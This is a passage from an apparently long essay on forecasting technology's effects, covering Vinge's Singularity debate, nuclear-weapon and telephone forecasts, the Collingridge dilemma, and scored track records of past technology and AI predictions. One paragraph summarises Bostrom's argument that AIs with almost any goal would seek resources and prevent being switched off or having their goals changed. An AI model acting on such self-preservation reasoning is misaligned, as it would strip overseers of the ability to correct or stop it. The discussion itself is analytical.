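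Large neural networks fit that description fairly well, because their developers train them on data rather than writing out what they should do. They came to dominate AI somewhat later than Vinge suggested, but his forecast was good. However, it covered the years before the Singularity, and he never claimed that our models of the future would fail in that period.

### Wall or fog?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Several accepted that superhuman intelligence was likely, or at least possible, but objected to the claim that nobody could know anything about what would come after it.

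The philosopher Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined separate claims. Progress might become extremely fast, and machines might become superintelligent, without the results being unpredictable. Calling the results unpredictable means that nobody could know them in advance, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody knows them now. Bostrom thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. For example, a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and it would have the values its makers gave it if they did not blunder. But he admitted that knowing its values might not reveal much about the world it would create. A person can know that a machine will fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what that universe would look like.

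The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the future is completely unpredictable only if nobody has any reason to think one outcome more likely than another. Nobody was certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, for example, but people had good reason to think Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Nielsen thought that even a world dominated by AI would plainly not be completely unpredictable, because the laws of physics would still exclude some outcomes. As far as physicists can tell, nobody can send a signal faster than light, and in 1982 researchers used facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. People may therefore be able to learn more about the limits on future machines without knowing how anyone will build them.

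Vinge had suggested in talks that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can and have built up sciences of mind that cover many possible kinds of thinker. He expected the future to remain foreseeable to some extent, though perhaps somewhat less than usual.

In the email discussion that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects do better than the analogy suggests. A butterfly has no idea what a person is thinking, but it flies away from large animals, including people trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans. Their behaviour roughly fits what humans do, at the level of detail that matters to the insects. Humans might likewise get a few important things right about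 minds they could never understand.

The butterfly comparison makes a good point, but not a very comforting one. Evolution shaped the butterfly's reaction over millions of years, during which countless butterflies reacted wrongly and died. People facing the first superhuman mind would have had no such practice. Avoiding large animals also doesn't protect a butterfly from a new insecticide, and people worried about AI would most like to foresee effects of that kind.

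Vinge conceded a good deal in his replies. He restated his claim to be that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the stronger claim, although his intuition still favoured it. He had also come to think it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, with much better unconscious processing underneath, like a human with extraordinary intuition. He also attached his sketch of a world after the Singularity, in which minds merge and split and the losers in a competition contribute to the result instead of dying. He called it a "possible flavor of unknowability", and he was clearly joking, but he was able to sketch such a world, so he did not really believe that nobody can say anything about it.

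Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and he complained that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come. This milder claim is much easier to believe, but it is no longer a reason to stop forecasting. Vinge himself said that if the change was gradual, thinking ahead about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death.

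### Predicting the result without the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an enthusiast for the Singularity, wrote in his contribution to Hanson's collection that he could not model it. Ten years later, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he explained how people can predict something about a mind they can't follow. An ordinary player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would be as good at chess as Kasparov. But the ordinary player can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

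Chess ratings show, against Vinge, that a greater mind's results can be very predictable even when its methods are not. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings, sacrifices or endgames, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can use it.

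The spectators do know that Kasparov wants to win, and they have a rating based on hundreds of his earlier games. A superhuman AI, however, might have a goal that nobody knows and no record of contests against all of humanity.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom made the argument that Goertzel disputed, that agents with very different final goals will often want the same things along the way. A machine that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make as many paper clips as possible can both use more computers, better technology and more raw materials. Neither will achieve much if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so each has a reason to prevent that. A forecaster could therefore expect an AI to seek these things without knowing its final goal. Bostrom did not claim to predict how it would get them, because a very intelligent agent might find a plan that no human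 would think of, and might even use undiscovered physics.

This prediction is weaker than the one about Kasparov because it describes a tendency among many possible agents. A particular AI might care more about obeying its makers than about collecting resources. Even an AI that wanted more resources could trade for them, invent substitutes or take them by force, and these would affect people very differently. Forecasters who use Bostrom's argument still have to say what the AI can do and what its makers have trained it to do.

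Max More, another of Hanson's contributors, expected a surge rather than a singularity, because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Forecasters know a fair amount about how long it takes to build a factory or pass a law, and an AI that depends on either will not change the world suddenly. This knowledge would be much less useful if the AI stopped depending on them, as Vinge thought it soon would.

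### Which effects remain open to forecasters

The three arguments exclude different things. For Vinge, the table uses the milder claim that he was willing to defend in 1998.

| Argument | Effects out of reach | Effects still open to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Those that depend on the content of a discovery nobody has thought of | Those that follow from each possible answer to a question people can already ask |
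| MacIntyre | Those that nobody can describe without a radically new concept | Those that people can describe by what they do, even if nobody knows how they will come about |
| Vinge | The particular plans and inventions of much greater minds | Physical limits, the likely winner of a contest with a known aim, and needs that many goals share |

Most of the effects that governments and workers ask about, such as cheaper office work or cheaper weapons, are in the right-hand column. The clearest exception is what people would do with an implant that gave them new kinds of thought. Vinge and MacIntyre have a strong case there.

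A technology's effects can be foreseeable at first and become impossible to foresee later. In the first year after AGI arrives, much of what happens may depend on prices, laws and habits that people already understand. If AI systems then make many discoveries, later events will increasingly depend on knowledge that nobody had when the forecast was made. A forecaster might do reasonably well on the first year and very badly on the thirtieth, and should therefore give vaguer forecasts with wider ranges for later years.

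None of this shows that people are good at forecasting the effects that can be foreseen in principle. Showing that requires cases in which someone wrote down a technology's effects before it existed, as a few physicists did for the atomic bomb.

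## Nuclear weapons and the telephone: effects that were partly foreseen

Two physicists described most of the atomic bomb's effects five years before the first one exploded. Early telephone engineers and journalists also foresaw much of what telephones would do. They wrote their forecasts down, so we can check what they got right and what they missed.

### Moonshine and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that talk of getting power from atoms was moonshine. In the wording that Atomic Archive's *The Nuclear Age Begins* reproduces, he was talking about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". That limited claim was true in 1933. Experimenters were firing protons at nuclei, which repel them because both have a positive charge. Nearly all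 the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. The remark has become a famous example of a failed forecast because the first nuclear reactor ran only nine years later, but the claim did not rule out power from later methods.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before in Rutherford's laboratory, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of neutrons could keep doubling in a chain reaction. After 81 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible.

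Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years on the wrong ones. Nobody knew that uranium nuclei could split until the end of 1938. He had described the invention by what it would do, as MacIntyre's villager might have described the wheel, but he had no way to tell when it would arrive.

### The bomb on paper

Even after the discovery of fission, physicists disagreed about what a bomb would be like. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about a uranium bomb so massive that it would have to travel by ship, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. Seven months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, realised that a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* then described the bomb's effects for the British government. At that point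 nobody had isolated even a gram of uranium-235, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

The 1940 Frisch–Peierls memorandum predicted that an atomic bomb would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful and destroyed most of the city.

Their forecast about radiation was right in outline. They expected it to kill people during the explosion and anyone who entered the area in the next few days, and they expected the wind to carry deadly material for several miles. Radiation did kill thousands of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But both bombs exploded high in the air, so less radioactive material settled on the ground than the two men had expected, and most people who entered the cities afterwards survived. The danger downwind became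 clear in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test sickened Marshall Islanders about 100 miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Frisch and Peierls also missed some physical effects. They wrote that the explosion would briefly be as hot as the inside of the sun, but they didn't mention burns or fires, which killed a large share of the victims. They didn't mention cancer either, although they knew that smaller doses of radiation caused delayed harm.

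In 1940, Frisch and Peierls thought that no shelter against an atomic bomb would be effective on a large scale, though deep cellars with clean air might be fairly safe. Few governments have tried to shelter everyone. Switzerland built enough shelter places for its whole population, but no war has tested them.

Frisch and Peierls wrote that, since there was no good defence, the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. They argued that Britain should therefore start work at once, even if it never meant to attack. The nuclear powers later adopted the same reasoning in their policy of deterrence. Frisch and Peierls predicted less well what Britain would be willing to do. They thought that the deaths of so many civilians might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but the British government agreed to its use against Japan in 1945 and tested its own bomb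 in 1952.

Frisch and Peierls forecast the bomb's effects much better than its arrival. They estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode, at about 600 grams. A note added to the memorandum in 1994 calls this "a surprising slip". They had assumed that neutrons would split nuclei about three times as readily as they really do, which made the critical radius three times too small. Because mass depends on the cube of the radius, the critical mass was about 30 times too small. The plant they proposed would have separated 100 grams a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. At that rate, a bomb 30 times as heavy would have taken ten months. They thought separating the uranium could take several months in the best case, but the first bomb was more than five years away.

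They had warned that the critical size was the one uncertain figure, and that the bomb would be harder to build if the critical size was larger than they thought. Their mistake about the size had little effect on their forecast of what the bomb would do, because a bomb that takes longer to build can still destroy a city.

### An arms race before the first test

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, advised the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) based much of its case on a forecast of what other countries would do. It argued that foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. It predicted that without an international agreement, an arms race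 would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought it might take as long as twenty years. The scientists' forecast was closer because they started from what Soviet physicists already knew. But it came true partly for a reason they hadn't given, which was that Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. Their longer-term forecast was right about the technology but wrong about the number of weapons. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, but didn't have as many warheads as the United States until the late 1970s.

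These insiders underestimated the bomb itself. They wrote that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. The largest American test of 1954 was about 750 times as powerful.

Franck and colleagues also misjudged public opinion. Polls had shown that Americans disapproved of using poison gas, so the scientists doubted that the public would support using the atomic bomb. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved. The scientists also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed and how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war did.

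Their gloomiest forecast was that an arms race would probably lead to war. They didn't trust deterrence, because an enemy could hide bombs in American cities in advance, while the United States would have to send its own by air. If international control failed, the only other effective protection they saw was to scatter people and industry so widely that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth attacking. Neither the war nor the scattering happened. Missiles, especially those on submarines, later made it very hard for an attacker to prevent retaliation. Frisch and Peierls had been closer to the truth about deterrence in 1940.

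The absence of nuclear war since 1949, when a second country got the bomb, is strong evidence against a high yearly risk but weak evidence against a low one. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the world would have had only about a 2% chance of avoiding one for 77 years. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%.

Franck and colleagues also warned that a surprise attack might ruin the chances of international control. The United States proposed such control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Vaynman (2005) wrote that how to control nuclear material and restrain an arms race was still unresolved. Nobody can know whether a harmless demonstration, which the scientists preferred, would have led to an agreement.

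### Electricity too cheap to meter

The best-known forecast about the peaceful use of nuclear power was much less accurate. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations now supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and customers still pay for the amount they use.

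Some of Strauss's defenders argue that he meant fusion, which was still a secret programme. Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejects this in *Too Cheap to Meter*, his history of the phrase. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest it. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he said he hoped to live to see electricity that cheap. When he was free to talk about fusion in 1955, he described it as a very distant prospect.

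People in the electricity industry saw the mistake immediately. The president of one power company called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel only reduces the bill to $80, because the customer still has to pay for the power station and the wires. Strauss knew a lot about atomic energy, but someone who knew less about it and understood electricity bills could have made a better forecast.

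### Pool's study of the telephone

The MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool found that the best forecasters of the telephone's effects avoided this kind of mistake. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he collected 186 predictions made over 65 years and compared them with what happened. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), he sorted them into four groups: predictions of a use alone, predictions of a use and the social change it would bring, predictions of a social change from telephones in general, without a particular use, and all the rest.

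Pool concluded that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, and that few people did. An engineer may know that a wire can carry a voice 100 miles but not whether anyone will pay for the call, and a shopkeeper may know the market but not the technology. Alexander Graham Bell considered both in an 1878 letter to possible investors, which described a city whose homes, shops and offices were all connected through a central exchange. Forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came mostly from journalists and reformers, rather than from telephone engineers or police experts.

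The table compares Bell's forecast and the one about crime with several that Elon University has collected.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell, 1878 | Exchanges will connect homes and businesses, first within cities and then between them | Right. A line across the United States opened in 1915 |
| Kate Field, journalist, 1878 | People hundreds of miles apart will see each other as they talk | Right, but video calls became common only in this century |
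| William Preece, British Post Office, 1878 | Britain needs telephones less than America does, because it has plenty of messengers | Right at first, as Britain adopted them more slowly. Wrong in the long run |
| John Carty, telephone engineer, 1891 | Telephones may work without wires | Right |
| John Carty, date not given | A world telephone system will unite humanity and bring peace | The system exists, but peace did not follow |
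| S. C. Gilfillan, writer, 1912 | Homes will have their own theatre, with sound and pictures, by 1930 | Right about the use. Most American homes had no television until the mid-1950s |
| Journalists and reformers | The telephone will defeat crime | Wrong. It helped the police, but it also helped criminals |

Carty was right about wireless telephones, which depended on physics, but wrong about world peace, which depended on what people said to each other and whether they wanted to agree. Gilfillan and Field foresaw how people would use new inventions, but Gilfillan was wrong about the date and Field didn't give one.

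Some of the most famous bad forecasts may never have been made. Rutherford B. Hayes is supposed to have asked, as president in 1876, who would ever want to use a telephone. But he didn't become president until 1877, and he had a telephone installed in the White House that year. Elon University also notes that some people doubt the story of a Western Union committee that dismissed the telephone as a toy.

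Pool's collection shows that good forecasts existed, but not that people at the time could have picked them out. According to Elon University, people predicted both that the telephone would help criminals and that it would help the police. If enough people make opposite predictions, some are bound to be right. Many predictions are also too vague to grade. Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 early predictions about the internet but didn't try to grade them because most were impossible to measure.

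Some forecasters could also make their own predictions come true. Pool thought the early expectation of cheap telephone service for everyone was partly self-fulfilling, because the people who expected it went on to build it. Even so, telephones didn't spread steadily, and about a million fewer American farms had one in 1940 than in 1920.

### Why the telephone companies missed gossip

Telephone companies understood the technology and the business, but they were slow to see that people would use the telephone to chat. Fischer (1990), a sociologist, found that the companies thought of the telephone as a successor to the telegraph and expected people to use it, like the telegraph, for short practical messages. In WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer says that for about half a century telephone directories told customers to be quick and get off the line.

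Customers used the telephone to chat anyway. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a telephone manager surveyed calls in 1909 and found that 30% were "idle gossip", lasting an average of 7.5 minutes. If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip took up more than 60% of all talking time. Many companies charged a flat rate for local calls, so long chats kept the lines busy without bringing in more money. A California company was advertising the telephone as a cure for loneliness by 1911, but according to Fischer, the industry as a whole began to change its view of social calls only in the 1920s.

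The use of the telephone for gossip was foreseeable. Some early forecasters had said that the telephone would bring people together and make them less lonely. But the telephone companies had a fixed idea of what it was for, and took decades to accept the evidence from their own customers.

### Mechanisms and choices

In both cases, forecasters did best when an effect followed from a mechanism they understood. Physicists could calculate the blast of an atomic bomb before one existed. The mathematician G. I. Taylor, for example, worked out how much of the energy would go into the blast wave and how much would only heat the air, and a British government committee used the result in its estimate of the damage. Telephone companies could not have calculated what their customers would want to talk about in this way.

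Forecasters could understand a mechanism and still miss some of its effects, as Frisch and Peierls did when they overlooked the fires an atomic bomb would start. People's choices were sometimes predictable. Franck and colleagues were right about the arms race, even though it depended on decisions in Moscow, because any Soviet government would have had a strong reason to want the bomb. Bostrom uses similar reasoning when he argues that agents with different goals will often want the same resources. Choices are harder to forecast when people have several attractive options, as a family with a new telephone does.

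*What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) recalls Pool's example of the difficulty. If three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, a forecaster should predict the third but expect to be wrong, because there is a 60% chance that one of the others will happen. The problem gets worse if a forecast depends on several choices. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of the physics but also has to guess three independent decisions, with a 60% chance of getting each one right. The whole forecast then has a 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 21%, chance of being right.

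The first step in a forecast about a new technology can therefore be reliable even when the last is not. Once engineers knew how to carry more calls on one wire, it was safe to predict that calls would get cheaper, but not that cheaper calls would lead to world peace.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that this kind of uncertainty makes it hard for governments to control technology. He argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its effects are then hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that many of its effects appear only when people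 use it on a large scale.

For example, a town council in 1905 could easily have planned its streets around trams, but it would have had little idea what cars would do to the town. By 1965 the traffic was obvious, but by then thousands of people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

Collingridge didn't think that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised governments to expect to make mistakes, to choose policies that they could easily correct or reverse, and to avoid depending on one technology so heavily that they couldn't give it up. For example, a government that is unsure about a new kind of power station could build one and watch how it performs before ordering twenty.

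The telephone companies' mistake about gossip was easy to correct in this way, because they only had to change their advertising and prices. The forecast about the bomb was harder to act on. Franck and colleagues foresaw the arms race in time, but the country was at war and the scientists had no power over the decision. Officials on the project were so angry about their report that they blacked out some of its sentences. Collingridge would have approved of the scientists' advice to demonstrate the bomb first or delay using it, because the government could still have used the bomb later but could not undo an attack.

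Keeping a decision reversible usually means giving something up, so following Collingridge's advice requires a rough forecast too, just as following the precautionary and proactionary principles does. Suppose that committing fully to a technology gains 10 if it turns out well and loses 20 if it turns out badly, while a more cautious version, which people can abandon, gains 8 or loses 4. The cautious version gains 2 less in the good case and loses 16 less in the bad one, so it is better on average if the chance of a bad result is more than one in nine. A government therefore needs some idea of whether that chance is nearer to 1% or 30%, though it doesn't need the exact figure.

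It also has to recognise which decisions it can't reverse. A country can dismantle all its nuclear weapons, as South Africa did, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them.

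## Technology forecasts whose dates have passed

Famous forecasts can't show how often long-range forecasts come true, because people remember them for being very right, like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, or very wrong, like Strauss's prediction of cheap electricity. A better test is to check every entry in a list of forecasts written decades ago. Several people have done this, and the share they judged right ranged from 3% to nearly 80%. The forecasters differed in skill, but the people scoring them also used very different rules.

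### The RAND panels of 1964

In 1963 and 1964, Gordon and Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, asked experts what the next fifty years would bring. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed as a substitute for a meeting. Gordon later explained in *The Delphi Method* that in a meeting the loudest person may prevail over someone with a better argument, and that people are reluctant to abandon an opinion in front of their peers.

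In a Delphi study, the experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers then send everyone the median answer and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. Experts who disagree strongly with the rest give their reasons, which the organisers circulate without names. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the process repeats.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied to at least one questionnaire. Just over half worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Pool, who later studied forecasts of the telephone, also took part. Six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, each answered four questionnaires.

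The automation panel forecast when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. An earlier, vaguer question about machine intelligence had divided the panel, with at least a quarter of the answers being "never". After Gordon and Helmer reworded it, the median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. When they explained in the last round that "understand" meant only answering questions in printed English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. AI systems that could read and answer such tests appeared only in the 2020s, so the panel was more than thirty years too early. The experts who had said 2025 or later were closest, but by the final round most of the panel had moved further from that view.

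Two panels forecast when a direct link between a brain and a computer would let people "extend" their intelligence. The science panel's median was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010. Both dates have passed without such a device. At least a quarter of the science panel had said it would never come. The result depends heavily on the question's wording. If it had asked only for a direct link, both medians would have been too late, because a paralysed man moved a computer cursor with a brain implant in 2004.

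The panellists were also too sure of their dates. Gordon and Helmer asked some panels when they would be 50% sure of an event and when they would be 90% sure. The wait until the 90% date was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50% date, but on the five-to-thirty curve it is about 2.5 times as long. If the 1.8 ratio also applied to the automation panel's forecast of the IQ machine, the panel was 90% sure of having one by about 2011.

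Looking back, Gordon listed 13 forecasts that were "on target", including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation. He listed fusion power, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars among the big misses. He called this a cursory review, and he seems to have counted some forecasts as successes even though they came true very late. The science panel expected automated translation in the early 1970s, but it became good enough for everyday use only in this century. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few, and 8 billion by 2100. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short review for RAND, put the second date about 80 years too late.

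*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers later asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. The Delphi method can bring experts closer to agreement on a forecast that is wrong.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges mark all of them. According to Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, the judges used a five-point scale, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or better.

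Fewer than half of the hundred forecasts that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" came true. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, about eighty should have, so their forecasts were badly calibrated.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than about half were in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment, and the improvements they made kept the trend going.

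Trend extrapolation didn't work everywhere, though. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that anyone who in 1966 had extrapolated the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than happened. Airliners, for example, nearly tripled their speed between the mid-1930s and 1960, but apart from Concorde they have hardly got faster since. Flying faster used much more fuel, while shrinking transistors usually made them cheaper. Forecasters who extend a trend therefore need a reason to think the next step will be affordable.

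Forecasters also need to know whether anyone will want a technology. Kay notes that fully automated grocery shops were technically possible by 1998, but customers didn't want them.

### Weapons for 2020

The most encouraging of these studies comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the weapons of 2020 from five 1990s sources, ranging from a formal report to a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements in their own fields, with at least four grading each statement. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. Graders could give partial credit.

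The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology scored higher. Those about sensing, command and electronic warfare scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50.

The score probably overstates how accurate the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti reasonably left out statements that were too vague to judge, but a reader in the 1990s could not have left them out so easily. If there had been forty of them and each had counted as a miss, the average would have dropped to about 0.51. Some of the remaining statements were also easy. One was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets, which the US Air Force had arranged in 1999, a year before the book with that forecast came out. Sources also contradicted each other. One predicted that an aircraft would carry an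 electromagnetic gun, while another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would, and an army that relied on the wrong source would not have benefited from the other's accuracy.

Kott and Perconti also admit a larger gap. They didn't count the important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, so a forecaster who predicted ten inventions correctly but missed the one that decides the next war would score 100%.

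Kott and Perconti compare their result with a much lower one from 2013, when Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye's rule was far stricter, because the event had to miss the predicted year by no more than 30% of the length of the forecast. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between late 2012 and early 2027. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it would also succeed if the event came in 1998, so their result mostly measures whether forecasters knew that something would happen by the predicted year, rather than when it would happen.

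### Devices and their effects

We can learn little from these scores about how well people forecast a technology's effects. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked Americans' predictions from those fifty years about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and the predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than those of the technologies themselves. Experts in a technology did no better than other people at forecasting it.

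Luke Muehlhauser, who later studied forecasting for Open Philanthropy, came to a similar view after reading many old predictions. In *Futurism's Track Record* he wrote that futurists had been fairly good at predicting what would be technically possible, but often gave dates that were too early and showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. He presented this as an impression and wished someone would survey the predictions systematically.

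### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil made an unusually large number of predictions for specific dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. According to the futurist Hines, Kurzweil graded his own predictions and claimed that 78% were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. Hines and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67%, and Hines was dismayed when he compared these figures with how Albright's independent judges had rated Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

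Outsiders rated Kurzweil's predictions much less generously. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited 34 volunteers to mark 105 of the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that, on average, they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. Kurzweil had done considerably better in an earlier assessment of his predictions for 2009.

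Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. He expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people might not know whether the other person was in the room. He also expected a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. Computers became much faster in the twenty years to 2019, as he expected, but few people bought virtual reality headsets, and convincing touch proved very hard to produce.

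Kurzweil and the outsiders disagreed partly about what he had said. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the 2009 results on the website LessWrong, a reader pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. "People wear computers in their glasses" was true in 2013 if a few thousand people are enough, but is still false if it means most people. Some statements were too unclear to mark with any confidence under either reading. When Armstrong asked for volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a reader asked what Kurzweil meant by a sentence about employees' "own learning and skill acquisition".

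A forecaster's score also depends on how the marker divides up the text. Suppose a paragraph makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right. A marker who scores each claim separately will give about 70%, while one who requires the whole paragraph to be right will give about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). For example, one reader gave Kurzweil 10–20% on predictions for which Armstrong had given him more than 50%, mainly because Armstrong counted a prediction as weakly true if most of it was right.

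The lower figure is fairer if Kurzweil's argument depends on all his claims being right together, and the higher one is fairer if each claim matters separately. For example, an investor in 1999 who wanted to know whether portable computers would sell didn't need Kurzweil to be right about artificial touch as well.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast is not yet due. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) notes that he had consistently predicted 2029 for machines that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. AI models have already fooled most judges in five-minute conversations, so his date was too cautious for an easy version of the test. A longer test with expert judges would be much harder to pass. His poor score for 2019 is a reason to doubt his descriptions of daily life, but it is weaker evidence against the 2029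 date because he based that on trends in computing and brain science.

### Early dates for AI

Herbert Simon, who worked on some of the first AI programs, made two famous forecasts that were much too early. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about four times that long for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match, in 1997. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That date passed in 1985, and more than forty years later machines still can't do all of it.

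Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted. Even if a generation is taken to be thirty years, the date of the 1967 forecast passed in 1997.

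Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* concludes from histories of AI that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work. According to one history, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Historians tend to quote the boldest forecasts, and a researcher who privately expected AI to take a century had little reason to publish a date.

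Recognising a cup on a cluttered table turned out to be much harder for a computer than proving a theorem. Early optimists about AI had reason to expect the opposite. Programs could already prove theorems and play draughts, which people find hard, so it seemed likely that easier tasks would soon follow. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where McCarthy, Minsky and others hoped to make a significant advance in one summer. They were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, but they badly underestimated how hard it was.

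The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a general reason not to expect AI experts to be good at predicting the first AGI. Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead because they have a theory tested against many earlier eclipses. AI researchers get plenty of feedback on whether their programs work, but almost none on how well they predict AGI.

### Do people expect AGI in their own lifetimes?

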